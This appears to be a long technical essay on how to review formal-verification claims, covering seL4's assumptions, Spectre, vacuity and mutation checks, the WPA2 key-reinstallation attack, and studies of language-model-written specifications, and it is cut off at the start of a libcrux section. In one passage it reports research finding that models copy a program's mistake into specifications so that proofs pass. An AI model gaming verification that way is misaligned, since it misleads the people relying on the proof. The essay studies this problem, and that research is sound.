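The zoo's first requirement is that entries never exceed coins. Entries never exceed pushes, by the first fact, so it is enough for the software to keep pushes from exceeding coins. The second fact shows that it can do this by locking the barrier. Under the third fact, successive pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the software must send the lock signal less than 760 milliseconds after the push that uses up the last coin. That deadline constrains the software, so it belongs to S.

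Suppose the hydraulic damper wears out, so two visitors can push the barrier 400 milliseconds apart. Software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets S, but the second visitor gets in free. The false statement is in E, so a better proof that the software meets S would not have prevented this.

Jackson and Zave keep facts and demands in separate descriptions. In a mixed list, a reader might mistake "pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart" for an instruction to the programmer, who has no way to carry it out. Observation could also refute each fact. For example, two pushes with no entry between them would refute the claim that pushes and entries alternate. Observation can't refute a definition, so definitions don't belong on a list of assumptions.

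Jackson and Zave didn't know how the turnstile would react to two lock signals in a row. It might ignore the second, or it might break. They therefore made no assumption about this in E and required the software to alternate lock and unlock signals. Such a requirement is useful whenever a fact is uncertain, because developers can prove that their own software meets it.

### Walking outward from the theorem

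The reviewer builds the list by starting at the theorem and following each translation between it and the machine in use. For each translation, the reviewer writes down what must be true for the result to still hold.

1. Specification: which facts about the world lead from S to R?
2. Source code: does the proof give the programming language its real meaning, and which functions did the verifiers assume to be correct?
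3. Compiler: does the machine code do what the source code does?
4. Runtime: what must the startup code, libraries and operating system do before and during the run?
5. Hardware: which parts must work, and within what limits of temperature, voltage and age?
6. Environment: what else can touch the machine, including other devices and attackers?
7. Operator: which settings, versions and habits does the result depend on?

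A proof checker can help list the assumptions about source code. The verifiers of the seL4 operating-system kernel list its entry points by hand, and their proof fails unless every function reachable from those points has either a proof or an explicit assumption. As a result, all the C code in a verified build is proved, assumed or never called. If it is unclear whether the proof covers a line of code, the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests changing the line and checking whether the preprocessed file that the prover reads changes too. If the file stays the same, the proof does not cover that line. For the runtime and everything outside it, people mostly have to look for the assumptions themselves.

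### The seL4 list

seL4 is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The verified version for 64-bit RISC-V processors has about 10,000 lines of source code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions about the code and the machine.

The Arm version contains about 340 lines of handwritten assembly, mostly to enter and leave the kernel and to access hardware directly. The proof assumes these lines are correct. If an entry routine saved a register wrongly, the verified C code would start from corrupted data.

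*Hardware.* The processor and memory must behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody may tamper with them or run them outside their operating conditions. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory breaks this assumption. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) adds overclocking and row-hammer attacks, and writes that no guarantee holds if the hardware misbehaves.

*Cache and address management.* A processor has data caches and a table of recent address translations, called the TLB. The proof assumes that the assembly code manages both correctly and that neither affects the kernel's behaviour. If the kernel failed to clear an outdated translation, a program could keep using memory that the kernel had given to another program.

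About 1,200 lines of boot code prepare the kernel at startup, and the proof begins after they finish. The proof therefore depends on a good starting state, just as the argument about the lift depended on the motor being off at the start. If the boot code leaves the kernel in a bad state, the proof guarantees nothing about any later step.

*Virtual memory.* The kernel protects programs from one another with virtual memory, which gives each program its own map of the machine's memory. This use of virtual memory is verified. But the map also affects how the kernel itself reaches memory. The verifiers worked out by hand which conditions keep that access well behaved, then proved that the kernel meets them. The proof checker could not detect a missing condition. If they missed one, the kernel could read or write the wrong memory even though every proof passed.

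*Direct memory access (DMA).* Some devices, such as network cards, write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. Whoever builds a product on seL4 must therefore make sure that these devices and their drivers meet this assumption. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device can write to, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers it.

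*Side channels.* The proof of confidentiality (that one program cannot learn another's data without permission) assumes that the model includes every route by which information can travel.

The Foundation also assumes that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. It considers both assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than the seven above.

A reader who stops there will miss some assumptions. Heiser notes that the verification covers only a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes conditions on how people set up the system. Components meant to be isolated must not have permission to write to each other, and confidentiality holds between the scheduler's security domains, not between arbitrary threads. These conditions come from the last two steps of the walk, where an integrator or operator has to act.

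### An assumption known to be false

The seL4 Foundation writes of the assumption about side channels, "We know this not to be the case." The model includes where the kernel stores information, but not how long anything takes.

A program can learn another program's secret through a shared cache without reading any memory it lacks permission to read. The spying program first reads its own data into the cache. The kernel then switches to the victim, whose reads push some of that data out. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, and a slow read reveals which part of memory the victim used.

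The kernel's developers had said this before they had a proof. In *Provable Security*, a position paper that set out the plan, Klein, Murray and colleagues warned that a proof about information flow would hold only "up to effects visible in the model". They didn't expect to prove anything comparable about timing in the near future. After they proved the theorem, a 2013 summary slide from NICTA, the Australian institute where they worked, reported it for 8,830 lines of C and noted directly below that it "doesn't cover timing channels".

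Spectre made the exclusion matter much more because it exposed many more programs, though the assumption was just as false in 2013 as in 2018. Earlier timing attacks generally needed a victim whose memory accesses depended on its secret, and programmers who handled cryptographic keys could write code to avoid this. With Spectre, an attacker can extract secrets through the cache even from code that looks harmless.

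Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reported in *Crisis*, written soon after the disclosure, that a program could use Spectre against the kernel itself. The group's answer to whether one program could attack another on seL4 was "an unequivocal yes". The kernel also needed a patch against Meltdown, a related processor flaw, and the patch slowed the kernel down.

The group planned to let programs on x86 processors ask the kernel to clear the processor's record of past branches whenever it switched to them, though this would greatly reduce speed. The kernel could not protect programs against the variant that reads past the end of an array, so each program's developers had to insert barriers in their own code. Part of the assumption therefore became the responsibility of people who may never have read the kernel's proof.

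Spectre refuted the sentence "secrets do not leak on this machine", but not the confidentiality theorem, which does not cover timing. Heiser's lecture slides *Stop the Leaks!* (July 2018) label a diagram of the proofs "SPATIAL ISOLATION ONLY!". The label is accurate, and it would help readers if it always appeared beside the confidentiality claim. The current FAQ describes confidentiality as guaranteed in one answer and states the timing exclusion under a different question.

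Removing the assumption has been slow. The proposed remedy, called time protection, divides the larger cache between programs, clears the smaller processor state at each switch, and pads the switch to a fixed length. Sison (2026) reports on the attempt to prove that time protection works in seL4 in *Where are we with Time Protection?* The original plan was to make the model record every memory address the kernel touches. Many existing proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, but the new record changed at more than 125 places. After the team repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained.

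Communication between programs is another difficulty. Copying data between separate areas of memory closed the timing channels but added roughly 19 to 34 per cent of overhead per page. A method with less overhead, which tried to clear the shared cache by loading other data into it, still leaked. The team is now using a processor with hardware support for dividing and clearing the cache. Until that work is complete, timing has to stay on the list.

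### What binary verification removed

*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) gives the earlier, longer list of assumptions, which begins with the C compiler.

Trusting the compiler meant assuming that GCC, a program of several hundred thousand lines, had no bug that affected the kernel. C's rules are ambiguous in places, so it also meant assuming that GCC compiled the code according to the interpretation of C used in the proof. Either assumption could be false even if the kernel's code contained no mistakes.

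The verifiers used a separate set of tools to prove that the machine code GCC produced for the kernel matches the C code, under the same interpretation of C as the main proof. They didn't try to prove the compiler itself correct. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* explains that the tools take the meaning of the machine instructions from formal models of Arm and RISC-V. If GCC miscompiles the kernel, the tools should fail to find a proof.

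This removes the compiler and the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program) from the list, but adds the smaller assumptions that the instruction models and the automatic provers SONOLAR and Z3 are correct. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that these two provers do not offer the same assurance as the prover used for the rest. Sewell and colleagues left out the assembly routines and the accesses that control hardware, so those entries stay. According to seL4's file of known caveats, the compiler comes off the list only for a build on which somebody has run the extra tools.

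As of 2026, the seL4 Foundation's FAQ lists binary proofs for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. On 64-bit Arm and x86, the proofs stop at the C code, so users of those versions still have to trust their compiler. Heiser (2021) announced the RISC-V result in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, but the *Verified Configurations* page lists a binary proof only for one 32-bit Arm board. That page is probably out of date, since it also describes the 64-bit Arm security proofs as unfinished, whereas the Foundation's *seL4 News* reports them complete. Someone buying a RISC-V product should still ask to see the binary proof result for the exact build.

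### Assumptions that only make the proof easier

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a post by the software writer Hillel Wayne in the newsletter Computer Things, separates assumptions that the result needs from those that verifiers add for convenience. Binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list, needs the assumption that the list is sorted because it doesn't work otherwise. By contrast, someone might write a function that pads any text to a given width on the screen, but prove it correct only for plain English characters because the full rules for the world's scripts run to more than a thousand pages. The function might still work for other scripts, such as Hebrew.

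Some assumptions are needed for the result, while others only make the proof easier, and the difference matters when an assumption turns out to be false. If the result needed it, the property may well fail, and the operator should act as though it has. If it only made the proof easier, whether the property holds is unknown until someone tests the case. A reviewer can tell which kind it is by looking for an input that breaks the assumption and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For example, an input that broke SP1's JALR condition crashed the prover, although the condition had seemed only to make the proof easier.

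Wayne also gives a case that is hard to classify. Programmers once argued that binary search was correct for numbers of unlimited size, but in many languages a large enough sum overflows. Whether one calls this a wrong property or a false assumption matters less than listing "no sum overflows" as an assumption.

He adds that many assumptions concern things outside the developer's control, such as whether the machine has enough memory or whether a supplier keeps its data format. These can become false long after deployment, so the list needs a date and someone to review it.

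### What standards require authors to declare

Several industries already require declared assumptions, though they differ in who must check them.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, makes Jackson and Zave's separation a rule. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which in the 2022 edition, as in earlier ones, describes the threats, the organisation's policies and the assumptions. Evaluators take the assumptions as true and don't test them, so the vendor may make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, such as locked rooms and trained administrators. The vendor must also match each assumption to an objective for those surroundings, so customers can see what they have to provide.

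Goal Structuring Notation (community standard version 3, 2021) is a way of drawing safety cases as diagrams. An oval marked "A" contains an assumption, which is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. An oval marked "J" contains a justification, which explains why the author argued in a particular way. A box with rounded ends contains context, such as the operating conditions or the meaning of a term. The marks help a reviewer see where the evidence stops. If a reviewer doubts an assumption, the author should turn it into a claim and support it.

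ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, covers components built before the supplier knows which car they will go into. The 2018 edition calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Its developer writes down the assumed safety requirements for the component and the assumed design around it, and the carmaker later checks these against the actual vehicle. If a brake controller's developer assumed that another unit would cut the power within 50 milliseconds, and the unit in this car takes 80, someone has to change the controller or the car.

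Verified software is often in the same position, because kernel developers don't know what people will build on their kernel. The automotive rule is the most useful of these for formal proofs because it assigns the check to the people who can inspect the real environment.

DO-333 (2011) supplements the avionics software standard DO-178C for developers who use formal methods in place of some tests. Under DO-333, these developers should describe and justify every assumption in a formal analysis, not just list the assumptions. This includes assumptions about the target computer and the range of the data.

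### A table for the assumptions

A table with five columns can hold what these standards ask for. Suppose the lift's controller runs on seL4, on a computer that also drives an internet-connected display in the lobby and stores the mechanics' passcode. Some of its rows might be:

| Statement | Why it is needed | Who must make it true | Evidence | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door sensor reads "closed" only when the door is closed | The controller starts the motor on this reading | Maintenance contractor | Bench tests, monthly inspections | The sensor and the lock contact disagree in the log |
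| Only the processor writes to the kernel's memory | The kernel proof excludes misbehaving DMA devices | Computer's builder | Parts list, review of the network driver | A checksum of the kernel's code changes |
| The kernel uses one processor core | The kernel proof covers only this case | Computer's builder | Build settings | The startup log reports a second core |
| The display's software can't learn the passcode by timing its reads | The confidentiality proof leaves out timing | Nobody at present; the owner should move the passcode elsewhere | None; known to be false in general | Probably not at all |
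| Mechanics install only version 3.2 of the controller | The theorem is about version 3.2 | Building owner | Signed installation records | The log shows another version number |

Each row should contain one statement, because a combined entry such as "the hardware and configuration are correct" would need several owners and several kinds of evidence. The second column should also record whether the result needs the assumption or the assumption only made the proof easier.

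The fourth row is the most useful to a buyer. A program that times its own reads leaves nothing in an ordinary log, so the owner can't rely on responding after a breach. When the last column is empty, the evidence has to be good enough before anyone uses the system, or the design has to change. When a breach would be visible, the owner can turn the entry into a threshold and monitor it.

### The objection that no list is complete

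Nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete. The proof would need a model of everything that could affect the machine, and that model would rest on its own assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's page leaves out the limit to one core, and the Foundation acknowledges in the entry on virtual memory that no machine checked whether the conditions there were complete. It nevertheless writes of being able to state "an exhaustive list of assumptions".

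The objection counts against calling a list complete, but it is a weaker reason not to make one, because the defects found in seL4 have been in areas on its list. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. This is the developers' own account, and some defects may have gone unreported. Still, in 2026 they used the list to direct an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic was among those that reported problems, and the resulting release, seL4 17.0.0, contained security-relevant changes.

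An entry can also cover an attack that nobody has invented yet. In 2013, people writing about seL4 had not heard of Spectre, but the entry "doesn't cover timing channels" already excluded the route Spectre uses to extract secrets. However, an entry can be so broad that it gives an engineer nothing in particular to check. "The hardware works correctly", for example, covers row-hammer attacks, cosmic rays and processor bugs. It is better to keep the broad entry and list the known ways it can fail in rows beneath it, each with its own owner and evidence.

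An author can truthfully say who made the list of assumptions, when, and which translations they examined. If an incident later turns out to depend on an assumption missing from the list, the author should add it and recheck the step of the walk where it belonged, since whoever missed it may have missed others there.

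## Testing whether the theorem is empty or about the wrong property

A theorem's list of assumptions can be accurate and complete even though no machine could satisfy it. If two assumptions contradict each other, the theorem applies to nothing, but the proof checker still accepts it, as Lean did with SP1's theorem about the SLTI instruction. A theorem can also apply to the right machine but guarantee much less than people think. The proof checker reports neither defect, so a reviewer has to test for both.

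### Why a false condition proves anything

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is never true, the statement is true whatever B is. For example, "If the lift's motor is both on and off, the passengers can fly" is true because the motor can never be both on and off.

A proof checker will accept any conclusion that is derived from contradictory hypotheses. Suppose a theorem's hypotheses include "the motor is on" and "the motor is off". From the first, it follows that the motor is on or the lift is safe, because an "or" needs only one true side. The second hypothesis rules out the motor being on, so the lift is safe. The same argument works with "the lift is dangerous" in place of "the lift is safe". A reviewer who suspects a contradiction can therefore try to prove the opposite of the conclusion from the same hypotheses. If both proofs succeed,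 the hypotheses contradict each other.

A theorem is *vacuous* if it is true only because its conditions can never hold. The term also covers theorems whose conditions can hold but which contain a part that makes no difference to whether the theorem is true.

### Requests that never come

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. Its designer wants it to grant every request eventually, and can write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

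G (request → F grant)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, can decide whether the formula holds.

Suppose somebody mistypes a signal name, so no request ever occurs in the model. The formula then holds even if the arbiter never grants anything, because there are no requests to grant.

Beer and colleagues proposed a test for vacuous formulas in 1997. They defined a formula as vacuous in one of its parts, on a given model, if that part does not affect whether the formula is true in that model (restated in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004). Their algorithm worked only for a restricted set of formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) extended the test to a much richer temporal logic and checked whether every part of a formula affects its truth.

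The test replaces a part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the model satisfies the harder formula, it would satisfy the formula with anything in that place, so the part is irrelevant.

For "grant", the harder choice is "false". Since "false" never becomes true, G (request → F false) means that no request ever occurs. For "request", the harder choice is "true", and G (true → F grant) means that grants never stop coming, whether or not anyone asks. Here are the results for three arbiters:

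| Arbiter | Every request is eventually granted | No request ever occurs | Grants never stop coming | Part that makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests never occur, and it grants nothing | True | True | False | "grant" |
| Grants each request at the next tick, and nothing otherwise | True | False | False | None |
| Grants access every third tick, whether or not anyone asks | True | False | True | "request" |

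All three satisfy the designer's formula, but only the second does so in the way the designer probably intended. The formula would still hold for the first if "fire alarm" replaced "grant".

When the model checker rejects "no request ever occurs" for the second arbiter, it also produces a run that contains a request. A grant follows the request because the original formula holds. Researchers call such a run an interesting witness, and an engineer can read it to check whether the system behaves as expected.

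Vacuity detection takes one more run of the model checker for each part of the formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik think it should accompany every model-checking run, and IBM's experience supports them. Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory and describes first runs, so it does not show how many finished proofs are vacuous.

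Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard some as meaningless. The result for the third arbiter may be one of the meaningless ones, because taking turns on a fixed schedule is a good design. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that one can strengthen without making them fail. On that view, the third arbiter's designer has nothing to repair but could publish the stronger theorem that grants never stop coming.

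Knowing whether the fault is in the model or in the formula also helps. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with specifications written before there is a system to check. It defines a specification as inherently vacuous if it can be simplified without changing its meaning, and shows that this is equivalent to being vacuous in every system. The arbiter's formula is not inherently vacuous, because the second arbiter satisfies it non-vacuously, so the fault in the first arbiter is in the model. But a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is empty for every system, and correcting the model will not help.

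### Looking for a contradiction, and for one real case

Most proofs about software don't use a model checker, but reviewers can look for the same defect by trying to derive "false" from the hypotheses alone. Certora's verification tool for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) automates this. *Common Pitfalls* explains that the tool removes each rule's assertions, adds the single assertion "false" at the end, and tries to prove the rule again. If the second proof succeeds, the first result is meaningless.

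Certora's *Checking Specifications* gives an example of a contradiction that is hard to see. A rule requires account 0 to have a balance of zero, but the contract aborts whenever anyone asks for that account's balance. No run gets past the requirement, so the rule passes whatever it asserts afterwards. Certora adds that real cases often come from combinations of requirements, which is why reading them one at a time is less reliable than running the check.

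The check requires one additional proof attempt per rule. It establishes only that at least one input reaches the assertions, and Certora warns that this is not a good measure of coverage. The tool therefore has further checks, listed in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, for assertions that are true in any state, conditions that the rule doesn't need, and invariants that provide no information about the contract's behaviour because they hold even in states it can never reach.

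In a proof checker such as Lean, failing to derive "false" from a theorem's hypotheses is weak evidence that they are consistent, because the contradiction may be hard to find. Exhibiting one concrete case that meets every hypothesis is better, because it proves that they don't contradict each other. For SP1's theorem about ADD, the case would be a row of 34 numbers that records 7 + 5 = 12 and a matching state of the reference machine. The easiest way to get such a row is to run a program and copy one from the table. Trying the same for SLTI would have immediately shown that its theorem was empty.

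The reviewer should check the case by ordinary computation as well as in the proof checker. If a project's own axioms contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything, including that a suitable case exists.

Finding one case that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses is easy for a single instruction but can take a lot of work for a whole operating system, where somebody has to build a complete starting state. Such a case shows only that the theorem covers something. SP1's theorem about JALR would have passed this check, even though one of its hypotheses excluded valid inputs.

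### A sorting program that returns nothing

A theorem can pass every check so far and still be too weak. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use the example of a program that sorts a list. Its specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

Suppose somebody proves that a program always returns a list that is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

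The vacuity test doesn't find the gap in the specification when the program is a genuine sorting program. Replacing "output[i] ≤ output[j]" with "false" gives the claim that the output never has two positions, which sorting [3, 1, 2] refutes. Every part of the specification matters, and its hypotheses don't contradict each other. But the specification is missing a condition, and testing the parts it has can't reveal that.

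The missing condition is that every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. If it required only the same values, a program could turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3] and still satisfy it.

A reviewer can expose the gap by *mutation*, which means deliberately breaking the program and trying the proof again. Here the reviewer replaces the program's body with "return an empty list". The proof still succeeds against the original specification, so that specification doesn't distinguish a sorting program from one that discards the data. With the missing condition added, the proof fails for the input [3, 1, 2], because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output.

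Tools can make such changes automatically and count how many the proof rejects. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a small Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for the method, and the verification tool OpenJML accepted it. The specification guarantees only that a lower-case letter becomes *some* capital letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. It also requires the input to lie between "A" and "z" in the character table, which excludes "+" and "~", although the method handles both correctly.

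The mutation tool made 33 altered versions of the method. The proof failed for 36 per cent of them with this specification and for 94 per cent with an exact one. These scores rank the two specifications correctly, but the percentages need careful interpretation. Two of the altered versions behave the same as the original, so no specification could have reached 100 per cent. An empty specification, which promises nothing, scored 9 per cent because OpenJML couldn't prove a range check in altered code. When Misu and colleagues removed the condition that wrongly excluded "+" and "~", the score rose only to 39 per cent, so the score is a poor guide to what needs repair.

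A mutation that deliberately damages the program gives much better evidence when the proof still succeeds than when it fails. If the proof succeeds and the damage is something people care about, the specification is too weak. If the proof fails, the specification may rule out the damage, or the prover may have run out of time. Failure is especially hard to interpret for handwritten proofs, because almost any change to the code breaks some step. The method requires a proof attempt for every mutation and finds only the gaps that the chosen mutations test.

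### What the proof used

Another check uses the proof instead of the program. Many automatic provers can report a *proof core*, the set of model parts they needed to reach the conclusion. Parts outside the core could change arbitrarily without affecting the proof.

Suppose the lift's manufacturer proves that the sensor reads "closed" at the moment the motor starts. The core contains only the rule that the controller waits for this reading before starting the motor, and nothing about the door or the lock. A safety theorem about doors that doesn't depend on the door is suspicious, and this one is actually about the controller's reading. The door could open a second later without contradicting it.

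Extracting a core often takes little computation beyond the original proof, but the core may include parts that the prover used but didn't need. To get a minimal core, the tool has to remove parts one at a time and try to prove the theorem again after each removal. The same conclusion may have several minimal cores, so a part that is absent from one may still be needed in another.

*Proof coverage* combines the cores of all the theorems about a system to find the parts of the model that no theorem depends on. Nothing has been proved about those parts, however many theorems there are. A part inside a core may still be only loosely constrained. For example, the line that produces the sorting program's output would be in the core of the weak theorem, which requires only that this output be in order. Coverage finds parts that the specification leaves out completely, while mutation is better at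 finding parts that it constrains too little.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi connections. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. Vanhoef and Piessens broke this handshake in 2017. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* notes that it had been free of attacks for 14 years and had a security proof.

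After the third message arrives, the device installs the key and replies with the fourth. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter called a nonce, which should never repeat while the key is in use. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. The device then reinstalls the key and resets the counter to its starting value. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

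The reset is harmful because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, *k*, that the device combines with the packet. Write *p* for a packet, *c* for its encrypted form, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If two packets share a nonce, then

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The string *k* cancels out. An attacker who knows or can guess the first packet can calculate the second without ever learning the key.

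Vanhoef's (2017) slides, also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, list earlier proofs that the negotiated key stays secret and that the encryption protocol is secure. The attack contradicts neither theorem, because the key does stay secret and proofs about this kind of encryption assume that nobody uses a nonce twice with the same key. Neither theorem guarantees that a device never installs a key it has already used, so the handshake could break the assumption about nonces.

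A search for contradictory hypotheses would have found nothing, because the handshake theorem was not vacuous. A mutation could have exposed the gap, since the proof that the key stays secret would still have succeeded if a reviewer had changed the device to encrypt every packet with the same nonce. But the model stops once both sides have the key, so it contains no packets to encrypt, and the reviewer would first have had to notice that it left out installing and using the key.

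The repair was also hard to get right by intuition. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) reports that an attacker could still force a device to reinstall the key for group traffic by combining handshake messages with the messages devices exchange around sleep mode. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and that formal modelling of the Wi-Fi standard would help.

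In 2020 cryptographers presented such a model for the Tamarin prover. It covers the handshakes, sleep mode and encryption together, and it allows the attacker to exploit a repeated nonce. They proved that, with certain countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the two sides authenticate each other. When they removed the countermeasures from the model, the key reinstallation attacks appeared. This mutation test is good evidence that the new theorem covers the harm the old ones missed.

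### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write specifications as well as programs, and researchers have begun to measure how often these specifications are empty, weak or wrong. This is hard to measure because the usual tools check a program against a specification and offer little help in judging the specification itself, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications? (2026)* points out. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, requires a model to prove its specification equivalent to a reference version, which works only where somebody has written a correct reference. In a pipeline that also requires a program and further proofs, it is often unclear whether a failure comes from the specification, the program or the proving.

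Misu and colleagues ran six language models with 11 prompts, and two older tools that use no language model, on 782 Java methods. They collected 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had verified. Of these, 3,395 (22.7 per cent) had no postcondition, the part that says what a method guarantees when it returns. In 1,888 cases the output contained no specification, and OpenJML had accepted the bare program. In another 840, the language model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so the proof was about a different program.

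The prompt made a large difference to how often verified specifications had no postcondition. About a third of those from two families of prompts had none, compared with 2.6 per cent from another family. Empty specifications are also easy to detect automatically, so this failure should be the simplest to prevent.

Weak specifications are harder to detect. Misu and colleagues tested each specification against five correct pairs of input and output, then altered the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, to see whether it rejected them. Only 35.6 per cent of the verified specifications both held on most of the correct pairs and rejected most of the wrong outputs. This percentage is rough, because two doctoral students who rated 100 specifications without seeing the scores agreed with the measure on only 67 of them. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also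 old by 2026.

In that experiment the language models worked from the code, which is a bad source if the code is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models both a requirement in English and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. People had written the programs for programming contests, and 500 were correct and 903 incorrect. A good specification describes what the program should do, so the proof fails when the program is incorrect.

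Wang and colleagues sorted the results for the 903 incorrect programs by running test cases against each specification:

| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the requirement, and the proof fails as it should | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| The proof fails, but the specification is wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| The proof passes because the specification copies the program's mistake | 48 | 27 | 36 |
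| The proof passes because the specification is too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| The tests could not classify it | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not a valid specification | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The two rows in which the proof passes are the dangerous ones, because a user would believe an incorrect program was correct. They cover 4 to 9 per cent of the programs, and in most of these the model had copied the mistake.

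The figure of one quarter is probably too low for GPT-5.5, because it tends to write elaborate specifications that the tests couldn't classify. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 of its specifications correct, while the automatic method found only 7. Wang and colleagues also turned off reasoning mode for all three models, which may have made them look worse than they are.

Copying the code into the specification makes a proof more likely to pass. On the 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed 22.7 per cent of the time when they saw only the code, but 18.5 per cent when they also saw the requirement. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape that grows by a ring at each step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is the expression the program returns, and the tool proved it immediately. Given the requirement too, it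 described how the shape grows from one step to the next. This was closer to the requirement, but the tool couldn't complete the proof. Rewarding a model for passing proofs therefore encourages specifications that copy the code, and these can't reveal a wrong formula.

Letting the models revise their specifications after feedback from the tool raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25 to 29 per cent. Feedback can also push a model towards repeating the program's mistake in its specification, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revising.

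Amster and colleagues measured whether language models can find such defects. Their benchmark pairs requirements with 3,234 formal statements in four languages, some faithful and some deliberately made defective. One part uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 of its defective entries still pass verification. In one, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification describes removing the last.

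The tool claimcheck has one model translate the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, so that the requirement cannot bias the translation. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. Claimcheck scored between 88 and 93 per cent across the four languages, where the score is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of defective ones caught. A single model that saw both the formal statement and the requirement, and had the same list of harmless rewordings to ignore, scored between 83 and 89 per cent.

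Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, claimcheck caught 88.4 per cent of the defects and the single model caught 95.9 per cent, so a reviewer who worries more about missing defects than about false alarms might prefer the single model there. The defects were artificial, such as an altered number or a negated statement, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot. People can use the same separation without software by asking a colleague who hasn't read the requirement to write down what the theorem guarantees.

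## Confirming that the proof was checked, and by what

A theorem can have sensible hypotheses and a faithful specification without anybody having checked its proof. Developers change code after proving something about it, skip slow proofs to save time, and leave gaps that they mean to fill later. A reviewer can find out in five steps:

1. Download the exact version of the source that the claim is about, along with the matching versions of the proof checker and libraries. Delete any stored results and rebuild everything.
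2. List everything the checker accepted without proof: axioms, unfinished proofs, and modules (files of code or proof) that the build settings skip.
3. For each module, compare its status in the documentation, in the comment at the top of the file, and in the build settings.
4. Check the proofs again with a program that other people wrote.
5. Write down what the result still depends on.

Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and other languages with a proof checker have equivalents, such as `admit` in F*. Searching the files for these words finds some gaps, but a build setting can make the checker accept a whole module without proof even if the module contains neither word. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof uses, including an extra one if the proof is unfinished.

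The list can also show that a finished proof relies on too much. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted. The proof's axiom list contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that comes from `native_decide`, a command that runs a compiled program and takes the answer as proof. Anyone who relies on a theorem proved this way is trusting Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker.

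A reviewer can test the build by adding a false assertion, such as 0 = 1, to each module in turn. If the build still succeeds, it isn't checking that module. In the cryptographic library libcrux, a false statement got into a module by accident, and the build succeeded.

### False statements in libcrux

The company Cryspen, which its main critic calls CE Labs in later pages, writes the library libcrux in the programming language Rust. Part of the library implements ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language in which Cryspen's developers prove that the code matches a mathematical specification.

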